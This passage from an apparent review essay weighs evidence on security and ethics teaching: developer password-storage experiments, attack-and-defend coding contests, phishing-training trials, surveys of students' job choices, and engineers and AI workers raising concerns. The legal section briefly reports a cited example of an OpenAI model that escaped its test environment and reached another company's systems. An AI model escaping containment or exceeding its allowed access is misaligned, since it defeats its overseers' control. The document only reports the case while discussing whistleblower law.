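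The table uses a low standard, because it counts even a single unsalted use of MD5. Only five of the prompted freelancers and two of the unprompted ones scored six out of seven on their first version. Some had a more basic misunderstanding of the task. Eight ended up using Base64, which one of them called "very tough to decrypt", although it only rewrites text in a different set of characters and anyone can reverse it without a key.

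Company developers chose better password protections than students or freelancers, according to Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*. Whether they were asked for security still affected their choices, but the summary doesn't give the number who protected the passwords unprompted. They also knew they were in a study, though a repeat of the freelancer experiment found no significant difference when the researchers were open about its purpose.

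Asking developers to plan seems to help less than asking for security outright. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports an experiment in which developers who had to write a specification before programming stored passwords slightly more securely than those who didn't. A randomly chosen developer from the specification group would score higher than one from the other group about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. A specification can't include protections its writer hasn't thought of, and across the experiment only 38% of developers remembered to hash passwords and 14% to salt them.

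### Does a security background predict secure code?

In *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (2017), Acar, Stransky and colleagues gave the same programming tasks to 307 active users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. One task was to store login details. Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) report that 162 participants (53%) did this securely.

Participants with more years of experience wrote more secure code. Those who reported a security background did not do significantly better than the rest, and students and professionals did not differ significantly. The finding about security background is only weak evidence against security courses, because Acar and colleagues did not assign anyone to receive training and "security background" is a broad description. People with a background in, say, network monitoring may never have learned how to store a password.

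Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies as suggesting that security experience is correlated with secure results, while general development experience is not. The Bonn students' years of Java experience didn't significantly predict their scores, but 70% of the students had two years or less, which left little variation to study. These conflicting results make it hard to predict from a CV who will write secure code, and none of them comes from a trial of a course.

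The choice of tools also affects security. Among the Bonn students who at least hashed the passwords, those using Spring all scored six, while those using JSF scored between two and six. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* tested five encryption libraries with 256 Python developers. Simpler libraries prevented some insecure choices, but developers still struggled when the documentation was poor or lacked examples. In 20% of the working solutions, the developer wrongly believed the code was secure.

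### How Build It, Break It, Fix It works

The password experiments test one protection that experts agree on. The Build It, Break It, Fix It contest tests a whole program by letting other people attack it. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three of these contests from 2015. Each had three phases of about two weeks.

In the first phase, teams write a program to a specification that includes security goals. One task was to write a pair of programs representing a cash machine and a bank. The programs had to prevent an attacker who could read and alter the messages between them from learning or changing a customer's balance.

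Teams earn points for passing tests and for speed. If each compulsory test is worth 100 points, an optional feature is worth 50, and a speed test gives 100 to the fastest program, 0 to the slowest and proportionate scores to the rest. Developers at work face a similar temptation, because speed and features bring immediate rewards, while a security hole brings no penalty until somebody finds it.

In the second phase, teams receive each other's source code and look for bugs. They have to prove each one with a test case that the contest's software can run. In the cash machine task, for example, an attacker might use a replay attack, recording an encrypted withdrawal request and sending it again. If the bank accepts the copy, the customer pays twice, even though the attacker never decrypted the message. Programmers can prevent this by giving each message a number that the bank will accept only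 once.

On the same scale, builders lose 50 points for an ordinary bug, 100 for a crash caused by unsafe use of memory, and 200 for a security hole. The attackers gain what the builders lose, but teams that find the same problem split the points, so four teams that find the same security hole get only 50 each. Splitting the points rewards teams that look for problems others have missed.

Builders repair their programs in the third phase. If one repair resolves ten test cases, those ten count as a single bug, so builders can recover points by showing that several attacks exploited the same flaw. The organisers check that each repair fixes only one flaw. In spring 2015, builders resolved 2,252 test cases with 375 repairs, so counting successful attacks would have greatly overstated the number of flaws.

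Ruef and colleagues found that programs in C and C++ were the fastest but more likely to have a security bug, almost entirely because of errors in handling memory. Teams that knew more programming languages wrote more secure code. These are correlations, since teams chose their own languages and methods. Teams that know more languages may have better programmers, so teaching students another language might not make their code safer.

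### What teams with security training got wrong

Votipka and colleagues spent six months examining 94 programs from four of the contests. They identified 182 vulnerabilities and sorted them by cause. Misunderstanding a security concept led to at least one vulnerability in 78% of the programs, while simple slips led to vulnerabilities in only 21%.

The cash machine task produced both slips and misunderstandings. One team knew about replay attacks and wrote code to reject any message number the bank had already seen, but slipped by forgetting to add new numbers to the list. Seven of the 27 teams had no defence against replay at all. Another team needed a different number for every encrypted message, but used a counter that restarted at 1337 with each new transaction, so the numbers repeated. The code did what the team intended, but the team had misunderstood what would keep it secure.

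Teams often kept data secret but didn't protect it from tampering. Of the 79 programs that needed a message authentication code (a secret-key alternative to a checksum), 23 (29%) didn't have one. Votipka and colleagues call this requirement unintuitive because encryption seems sufficient. Only one of the 94 programs had a vulnerability caused by strcpy, an unsafe C function that some systems courses use in their teaching code.

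About three-quarters of the teams entered as the final part of an online course sequence that included software security and cryptography. Even if every team from outside the courses had a conceptual error, roughly 70% of the course teams must have had one for the total to reach 78%. The courses clearly left gaps, but they may still have helped a great deal. There was no comparable group without training, and untrained teams might have made twice as many errors.

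Entrants had also chosen to take part. The course teams had to succeed in the contest to receive their diploma, and the others could win prizes of up to $4,000. Participants averaged 8.9 years of software development experience. An ordinary undergraduate class would be less experienced and probably less motivated, and might well do worse.

The contest and the password experiments reveal different problems. Contest teams knew that security mattered and that rivals would attack their code, so their errors mostly show what they didn't understand. A lesson on tampering and replay might have helped them, but a reminder to "be secure" would have added little. The Bonn students who could explain hashing but didn't use it would probably have benefited more from a line in the assignment asking for it than from another lecture.

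### Testing secure coding after a delay

None of these experiments taught people something and tested them again months later. The Bonn researchers gave each student one task, and the contest came at the end of the online courses. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people can do at one time than of how long they retain what a course taught them.

A delayed test would need to distinguish remembering a method from using a current one. One Bonn student chose MD5 because he had used it before and considered it secure. Another said he would have done the same if the task hadn't asked for security. Both remembered an outdated method. The test should therefore give credit for looking up current advice and little for naming an old function.

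Teachers have been putting security into introductory courses for years. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2016 article by Taylor and Kaza on "security injections", which added secure coding to such courses at Towson. To test such a lesson, a department could teach password storage to a random half of its first-year students. A year later, all of them would build a booking website in a databases course, with instructions that didn't mention security. If the lesson raised the share of students who protected the passwords from 10% to 30%, a test with about 60 students in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

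Taking part in the Bonn experiment might itself have taught students about security. Afterwards, Naiakshina and colleagues told the unprompted students what the study had been about, and most participants said they had learned a lot from the deception and would be more aware of security in future jobs. Finding that you have just stored passwords in plain text may be more memorable than hearing that other people do. But the researchers did not give these students a second task to see whether the awareness lasted.

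### Specifying and reviewing code that an AI agent writes

Students can now ask a coding agent for a complete website without writing the registration code themselves. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that the agent's default choices then determine how secure the site is, and that often nobody reads the relevant code. The paper describes an experiment much like the one in Bonn, with agents in place of students. It compares security-focused and neutral prompts across 400 web applications generated by two tools.

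A student directing an agent is in a similar position to the researchers who hired the freelancers. The researchers were imitating a client who knows little about security. When a freelancer handed in plain-text passwords, they asked for secure storage, then accepted anything that looked hashed. Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, four produced a solution that scored six out of seven, eight used a fast hash function without a salt, and six used Base64 or reversible encryption. An agent may choose better than these freelancers, but a student who can't tell the solutions apart would accept all 18.

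Specifying security therefore takes more knowledge than adding "make it secure" to a prompt. A student has to know which attacks to expect, such as a replayed withdrawal, describe how the program should respond, and decide how to test that it does. For the cash machine, the test could be to send the same encrypted request twice and confirm that the balance changes only once.

Several studies examine how reliable coding agents are. In *SecureVibeBench* (2025), all the agents did poorly at producing code that was both correct and secure, although newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates whether agents copy insecure patterns from the surrounding code. If they do, a student who has an agent add a feature to an old project could spread the project's existing flaws.

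*PRECEPT* (2026) examines whether an agent that has fixed a vulnerability introduces the same type of flaw again on a later task. Between sessions, an agent keeps only its memory and its instruction files, which are notes it reads before starting work. A student could put a rule about password storage in an instruction file so that it applies even when nobody remembers to ask for it. However, these studies measure what agents do, so they would not show whether a security course makes students better at directing agents.

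People may need prompting to think about security when they review code, as well as when they write it. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 44 freelancers to review code instead of writing it. Each saw working code that stored passwords insecurely. According to the team's 2022 summary, the effects of prompting and the reviewers' awareness of security were similar to those in the programming experiments. A student who wouldn't think to hash a password may also fail to notice when an agent hasn't hashed one.

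Vulnerabilities that come from misunderstanding are harder for reviewers to find than simple slips. In the contest programs that Votipka and colleagues studied, rival teams exploited 71% of them, compared with 97% of the slips. Reviewers can spot a faulty line by reading closely, but they won't notice a missing protection unless they know it should be there.

Practice in writing code may still be good preparation for reviewing it. Ruef and colleagues found that teams that had also built a qualifying program were significantly more likely to find security bugs in other people's programs. Better programmers may just be good at both, but a department that replaced most of its programming assignments with prompting exercises would risk producing weaker reviewers.

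## Field trials of security training at work

Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing a password or installing harmful software. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations to find out who falls for them. These tests are one of the few large sources of evidence on how people behave at work after training about a risk, which is Kirkpatrick's third level.

### How a simulated phishing trial works

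Suppose a hospital randomly splits 2,000 employees into two groups, then emails them all a fake notice about a change to its vacation policy, with a harmless link. Employees in the first group who click see a web page explaining how they could have spotted the trick, while those who click in the second group see only an error message. Software records every click. The next month, the hospital sends a different email and compares the two groups' clicks.

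Embedded training is a lesson that appears straight after a mistake. Only people who click receive it, so without random assignment, a comparison of trained and untrained staff would largely compare careless people with careful ones. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at a large research university, where everyone who clicked saw a training page. About 20% of those who clicked on one email also clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. That estimate depends on their statistical adjustments, because they had no comparison group of people who clicked but weren't trained.

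### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial that included an untrained control group. UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees during eight months of 2023. The employees were randomly assigned to five groups of about 3,950. Those in the control group who clicked on an email saw an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a static page of general advice, an interactive exercise, or a version of one of these adapted to the email.

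The table shows five of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Control group who clicked | Range across the four training groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the training groups' click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 simulated messages. If each email counts equally, the control group clicked on about 138 messages per 1,000 and the training groups on about 120. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email affected the click rate far more. An employer that sent the vacation email before training and the password email after it could see the click rate fall from 31% to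 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

The average probably understates how much the training pages helped people who saw them. Only about 10% of staff clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the end, so for much of the trial many people in the training groups had not yet seen a page. If the pages helped only those who had seen one, the effect on them could have been several times larger than 1.7 points. An employer still gets only the 17 fewer clicks, because embedded training cannot reach people before their first mistake.

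All staff, including the control group, also had to take an online security course every year, much of it about phishing. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between clicking and the time since the course. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to repeat it. If the course gave protection that wore off over the year, those who had just taken it should have clicked less. This comparison would not show a small permanent benefit, however, because no group skipped the course.

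Most people barely looked at the embedded training. Between 37% and 51% of visits to the page, depending on the format, lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks tracking may account for some of these. More than half of all visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in 24% of cases.

People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were given one but didn't finish it. This could be a selection effect, since people chose whether to finish. Ho and colleagues give a reason to doubt that explanation. Conscientious people should be more likely to finish either kind of training, yet people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But answering every question in an exercise takes more effort than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so finishing an exercise may be a better sign that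 someone is careful.

### More clicks after training

In an earlier trial, embedded training seems to have made matters worse. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that employs more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. In one half of the group, anyone who fell for an email, for example by entering a password, saw a training page they could ignore. The other half got no training page.

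The half with the training page clicked 3,593 times (about 61 clicks per 1,000 emails), and the other half clicked 3,087 times (about 52 per 1,000). The trained half also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times compared with 2,155).

A false sense of security is one possible explanation. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. The page's format is unlikely to be the whole reason, because static pages slightly reduced clicks on average at UC San Diego Health.

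The company also tested warnings placed above suspicious emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked on about 101 emails per 1,000, compared with 36 for those who saw a short warning and 33 for those who saw a detailed one. The warnings made a much larger difference than training did in either trial. Similarly, a line asking for secure storage changed what programmers did in the password experiments. However, the company put the warnings only on its simulated emails, and some people may have learned to treat them as a sign of a test. Warnings might be less effective if they also appeared on genuine messages.

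*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial at a partner company, designed to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees were tested with three simulated phishing emails. Training reduced later mistakes, but so did a message that only warned people about the consequences of failing again. Because few employees read the lesson, the researchers concluded that the benefit came from reminding people about phishing. Sending the training a day later worked as well as showing it immediately. Neither rewarding employees for reporting phishing nor making the most susceptible ones complete the training had an observable benefit. The trial was too short to show how long the effect of a reminder lasts.

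### Reporting suspicious messages

An employee who reports a phishing email can protect everyone else, because the security team can then block it. In the 15-month trial, the company added a reporting button to its email program, and 29% of participants used it at least once. They reported at a steady rate throughout. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

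Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun estimated that if an attacker emailed 100 people at a company of 1,000, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, the first probably within five minutes. About 68% of reports were accurate. Software filtered out most of the mistakes, which left the IT department with only one or two emails a day to check by hand.

Employees who were told they had caught a malicious email went on to report more. But the comparison group included employees who had reported only legitimate emails, so those who got the confirmation may already have been better at spotting phishing or keener to report it.

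### How long training lasts and what renews it

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied a German state surveying office that required all its staff to attend a three-to-four-hour security tutorial. At different times before and after the tutorial, the researchers asked separate groups of volunteers to sort 20 email screenshots into phishing and genuine.

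The answers were scored for sensitivity, which is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as people get better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. Average sensitivity was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 straight after it and 1.60 four months later. People recognised 62% of the phishing emails before the tutorial and 80% straight after it.

After six and eight months, scores were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. Only 37 and 54 people were tested at those times, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit, and six months is only a rough guide to when a reminder becomes useful. The effects of other training may fade faster. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Zhang in which the improvement from a single session disappeared after one month. At Toronto, students' confidence about ethics also fell between terms and recovered after another module.

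Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave four other groups a reminder: a long text, a video, two interactive examples, or a short text containing only tips for detecting phishing. All except the short text raised scores significantly above their level before the tutorial. The video and the interactive examples still showed a benefit six months later, and the office decided to send both to all staff every six months.

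The evidence that these two reminders outperform the long text is weak. In the follow-up, only 12 people had seen the interactive examples, 17 had seen the video and 17 had seen the long text. The long text also did about as well as the other two after 12 months on the published averages, although Reinheimer and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that its benefit was no longer significant. An employer could reasonably choose any of the three.

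### Why knowledge tests look better than click records

The German volunteers knew they were looking for phishing, and the screenshots showed the address behind each link. They may have done worse with a real email that arrived between meetings. In terms of Rest's components, the test required only judging, while a real email would also require noticing. This difference helps explain a pattern across the field.

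*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies. Training had an average effect of d = 1.02 on outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes, but only 0.36 on behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would score higher than about 85% of untrained people on knowledge and attitudes, and about 64% on behaviour.

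The 95% confidence interval for behaviour runs from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true average effect could be zero or quite large. Prümmer and colleagues describe a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion. Some of the behaviour studies also relied on what people said they did, according to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog.

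Attention during the training differs too. Laboratory volunteers have set aside time to take part, and in one study that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent 15 minutes on the training. An employee who clicks on a simulated email is in the middle of something else. Researchers also often test people straight after the lesson, before they have had time to forget it.

Some workplace studies report better results because they compare clicks only with an earlier month. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that unsafe actions fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year, in a programme that gave feedback immediately after each simulated email. Training may have caused much of that fall. But the lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many people may have been on holiday, and the UC San Diego Health results show that the email alone can change click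 rates a lot.

Making people finish the training may not close the gap between knowledge and behaviour. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested mandatory training at a US financial technology company. They randomly assigned employees to lecture videos with a quiz, the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Among the 12,511 people who completed the study, 10.5% of trained employees clicked on a simulated phishing email, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. Reporting rates were also similar (9.7% and 8.9%).

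Neither difference was statistically significant, but the untrained group had only 462 people. The margin of error on the difference in click rates is therefore almost three percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of the size found at UC San Diego Health. The results are still evidence against a large benefit, even when people have to complete the lesson.

### How far the results apply to computing graduates

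Most people in these trials were not software developers. UC San Diego Health's staff included doctors, nurses and administrators, and Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun were unsure whether their findings would hold at a software company. In their trial, office workers who used computers every day reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 8% among employees who mostly used a single program, such as shop staff.

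The lessons were also much shorter than a university course. People closed the training web page within seconds, so the trials provide little evidence about what students retain from a term of lectures and marked assignments.

Spotting a phishing email also differs from objecting to an unsafe product. The email exploits a moment of inattention, and the safe response is to ignore it or press a button. Nadia has weeks to think about the hospital program, so a brief lapse matters less, but she has to challenge her colleagues. Training could fail to stop her from clicking on a bad link and still help her argue for a trial, or it could do the opposite.

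Like the food experiments, the phishing trials are a closer match for routine decisions, such as whether to paste a customer's records into a chatbot. An employer could test training for these decisions in much the same way, and could also test a warning that appears when the pasted text looks like a medical record. The results with email warnings suggest that the warning might work better than the training.

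## Surveys and interviews about job choice and raising concerns

Most graduates choose an employer only every few years, and many will never openly challenge one. Researchers can't count these decisions the way they count clicks on fake phishing emails, so they mostly ask people what they did and why.

### What students look for in a job

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Ninety of them were in their final year or had just graduated. Respondents ranked six considerations, plus one of their own if they wished, from 1 (most important) to 7.

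| Consideration | Average rank, all respondents | Average rank, final-year students and graduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay and benefits | 2.31 | 2.47 |
| Professional development | 3.26 | 3.22 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| Location | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 | 5.09 |

Ethical concerns ranked last of the six factors in both groups. But a low rank doesn't always mean that a student ignores ethics. A student who rules out weapons companies at the start, then chooses among the rest by salary, could honestly rank pay first.

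Of all respondents, 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, as had 70% of final-year students and graduates. The rate varied a lot by university. At Toronto, which runs the ethics modules described earlier, 15 of 19 had applied, compared with 6 of 15 at Queen's University in Ontario. This is only weak evidence against the modules, because the big companies recruit actively at Toronto and applicants can still turn down an offer. One respondent said that a company's military cloud contracts would not stop them applying but would be a factor in whether they accepted a job.

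### How the survey looked for conflicts

Abdalla and colleagues wanted to compare what students believed with what they did. They asked about five issues: military use of the student's work, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy, and harm to mental health. For each issue, students chose no concern, slight concern, concern or strong concern. Only "strong concern" meant that they would refuse to apply to any company involved. The two middle options meant that they would avoid certain teams but still apply to others at the same company.

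The survey software then checked these answers against the companies each student had applied to. If a student objected to military work but had applied to Amazon, which has military contracts, the next page gave examples of the company's activities. The page also asked whether the student already knew about them and whether the information changed their mind about applying.

Of the respondents with this kind of conflict, 55% said they were now less likely to apply. Some may have given the answer that sounded right, because they had just read examples of conduct they disapproved of. Nobody checked whether they withdrew an application.

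Some of the apparent conflicts may not be real. On the environment, 14 final-year students and graduates answered the question about what they already knew, but only seven people in that group had expressed strong concern. At least half of the 14 must therefore have chosen an option that allowed them to apply to other teams. The survey recorded which companies they applied to but not which teams, so they may have done what they said they would.

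Ignorance of the issues explains some of the applications. Students answered the question about prior knowledge 72 times across the five issues. The information was new to them in 27 cases, and in the other 45 they had known at least part of it when they applied. These figures are only a rough guide, because between 12 and 17 people answered for each issue and one person could answer for several.

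### How students justified their choices

Two of the researchers sorted the written explanations into categories that they developed from the answers themselves. The table groups the main arguments.

| Justification | What students argued |
| --- | --- |
| Little harm | A company that collects data on millions of people is unlikely to hurt any one of them |
| Someone else's responsibility | Managers, lawmakers or the users should deal with the problem |
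| Replaceability | Another person would take the job and might do it worse |
| Distance | Their own team would not work on the harmful product |
| Inevitability | Any company that grows large enough ends up doing something similar |
| Reward | The salary and the name on a CV outweigh the concern |
| Need | They could not afford to be selective |
| Agreement | Working for the military would be an honour |

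The most common type of explanation students gave for their level of concern was moral disengagement, which appeared in 18% of responses. Moral disengagement lets people act against their own moral standards without feeling guilty, for example by playing down the harm, passing the responsibility to someone else, or redescribing the action as a good one.

Some arguments in the table are not moral disengagement. A student who takes a job for the money and admits that doing so is wrong has kept their standards but decided not to follow them. Someone who is proud to do military work has no conflict to explain away. The replaceability argument is harder to classify because it may be true. If an equally skilled person would fill the post the next day, turning it down might prevent very little harm, and an ethics teacher would have to answer that argument rather than just label it moral disengagement.

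Students in the two countries also tended to give different reasons. Canadians more often described desperation, and one said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Americans more often mentioned the size of the reward. A course that taught students to spot weak excuses might influence those drawn by the reward, but it would not ease anyone's need for money.

### What the survey can show about teaching

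Almost all the respondents had received some ethics teaching. Abdalla and colleagues checked the degree requirements at universities with more than one respondent, which accounted for about 83% of the sample. Of these universities, 56% required a standalone ethics course, and all but one of the others had compulsory modules. Without an untaught group for comparison, we can't tell whether the teaching had no effect or whether students would have ranked ethics even lower without it.

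The courses may also have taught little about choosing a job. Abdalla and colleagues read syllabi from the six universities with the most respondents, and only one presented students as future workers with moral responsibilities. They also noticed that respondents' concerns roughly matched what ethics courses usually cover. About 48% of final-year students and graduates had no concern about military use of their work, compared with 22% for privacy. Just over half of the syllabi that Fiesler and colleagues analysed in 2020 covered privacy and surveillance, and none covered military uses. This fits the idea that students worry about what they have studied, but some respondents supported military work for patriotic reasons, which they are unlikely to have learned from a syllabus.

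The sample was self-selected. Abdalla and colleagues recruited respondents through university departments, teachers and Reddit, and did not pay them. People who complete unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so typical students may care less about these issues than the respondents did.

None of the five issues was catastrophic AI risk, and the results might not carry over to it. Applying to a company whose privacy record you dislike looks like a compromise. But a student who fears that people will lose control of advanced AI may apply to a leading AI company to work on its safety team, so applying could be a way of either acting on the concern or ignoring it.

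### What students think their peers and employers value

Respondents also picked the statement that best described the views of most job-seeking computer science graduates. Abdalla and colleagues concluded that students underestimate how much their peers care. For example, 22% of final-year students and graduates had a strong concern about privacy, but only 1% thought most job-seeking graduates did.

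That comparison is less striking than it looks. If 22% of graduates are strongly concerned, most are not, so a perfectly informed student would not choose "strong concern" to describe the majority. The answers at the other end of the scale are better evidence. Only 26% had no concern about harming people's mental health, but 43% thought that most graduates had none. For the environment, the figures were 21% and 37%. These students underestimated how many graduates were concerned, at least among the kind of people who answered the survey. This could matter at work, because an engineer who expects no support from colleagues has less reason to raise a concern.

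Sarder and Fiesler (2022), in *Entering the Techlash*, asked what students think employers want. They interviewed 12 students about to graduate from the University of Colorado Boulder with computing degrees, and did not tell them beforehand that the study was about ethics. None believed that knowing about ethical issues would help them get a job, and many thought it would put employers off. Most did think this knowledge would help them do the job better.

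Almost all the interviewees said they would overlook most ethical problems for a high enough salary, and some seemed surprised to be saying it. Only one talked about trying to improve a company from the inside. Another had turned down Tesla after reading about its treatment of women and minorities, reasoning that an intern could not change anything. Most of those who had taken ethics modules in technical courses found them cursory, and one described a typical module as a reminder on the last day of class that ethics exists.

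Abdalla and colleagues cite a 2024 study of eight undergraduates, by Hana Darling-Wolf and Elizabeth Patitsas, for a similar point, that students do not see ethical behaviour in computer science rewarded by their peers, their universities or their pay. Both samples are so small that the agreement between the two studies is suggestive at best, and both studies recorded what students believe about employers, not how employers treat applicants. Even a mistaken belief could weaken teaching, though, because students have little reason to practise a skill they expect to count against them.

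### What software engineers did about their concerns

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked people already working in software whether they had ever had an ethical concern about a system they were asked to work on, and what happened next. They received 115 responses in mid-2022, from people with an average of 17 years' coding experience, and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

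The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Five people worried about navigation software for autonomous drones, and three about software putting people out of work. The outcome depended partly on how much of the business the concern called into question.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
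| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and traced it to a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that could wrongly deny people insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened dismissal, and the engineer quit |
| A whole product | A telecoms device that the engineer suspected was for government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless because it was already in use, and worked less hard on it |
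| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it, because that meant asking the founders to close the company |

When the same engineer raised both problems, the crane error led to an investigation and the insurance problem led to a threat, so the engineer's education can't explain the difference. Several serious crane accidents had already made the first company nervous about its simulations, and fixing them was in its own interest.

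Some engineers succeeded by appealing to such interests. One researcher feared that a face recognition project would lead to surveillance. The researcher argued that the team was understaffed and persuaded managers to switch to the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Others refused outright. An engineer on hospital software, in a position much like Nadia's, thought that a rushed update would endanger patients and told a manager that the work would not happen, even if that meant a formal warning or dismissal. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

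Resigning had mixed results. One company hired a replacement, while another company's client cancelled the project. Some people stayed and deliberately did poor work, which may have limited the harm but could also have left users with unreliable software.

Money was the obstacle people described most plainly. Families, debts and medical conditions made it harder to object, and savings made it easier. One person was able to leave because of a life insurance payment after their father's death. An interviewee pointed out that engineers in the US on H-1B work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and cannot quickly find another. People were reluctant to speak up under hostile managers, but also under friendly ones, because they didn't want to upset a boss they liked.

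Widder and colleagues concluded that ethics teaching should spend less effort on spotting problems and more on building the power to resolve them. They suggested lessons on negotiation, whistleblowing, unions and career planning. Their evidence shows that power matters to people who already have a concern, but because they recruited people who had noticed a problem, it can't show that noticing is the smaller difficulty.

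### AI workers who raised safety concerns

Several disputes at AI companies have become public since 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

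Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI who now runs an AI safety think tank. In October 2026, three former OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

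The reasons for these dismissals are disputed, and we know only about the cases that became public, so they don't establish how often AI companies retaliate. Concerns that a manager quietly resolves or an employee never raises rarely make the news. But students who read coverage such as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) could still conclude that they will lose their jobs if they speak up.

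The public record of these disputes covers contracts, objections and dismissals, but does not establish that an ethics or safety course led any of these workers to speak. Some of them worked on safety for a living, so they were much more likely than an ordinary developer to notice a risk, whatever they had studied. To find out whether courses mattered, researchers could interview both people who raised concerns and colleagues who saw the same problem and stayed silent, asking about their education before discussing the dispute.

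### Legal protection for AI workers

The US has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. A dangerous AI system may not break any law. They give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

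California's SB 53 protects some safety disclosures, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it sets a high threshold. The risk must be "catastrophic", meaning it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. Nadia probably couldn't meet the threshold. A program that ranks older patients too low could do serious harm at one hospital without anyone being able to show in advance that it would hurt more than 50 people.

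Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers. Employees who reasonably believed such a danger existed could report it inside or outside the company. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues support these proposals but think gaps remain. In October 2026, the nonprofit National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Grassley's bill.

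A law like this would help people who have something to report but are afraid to. They might still have to prove why they lost their job, which is the question in dispute at OpenAI. A graduate who has never heard of the law can't consider it when deciding whether to speak up, so teaching and legal protection may depend on each other.

### Weak teaching or weak power?

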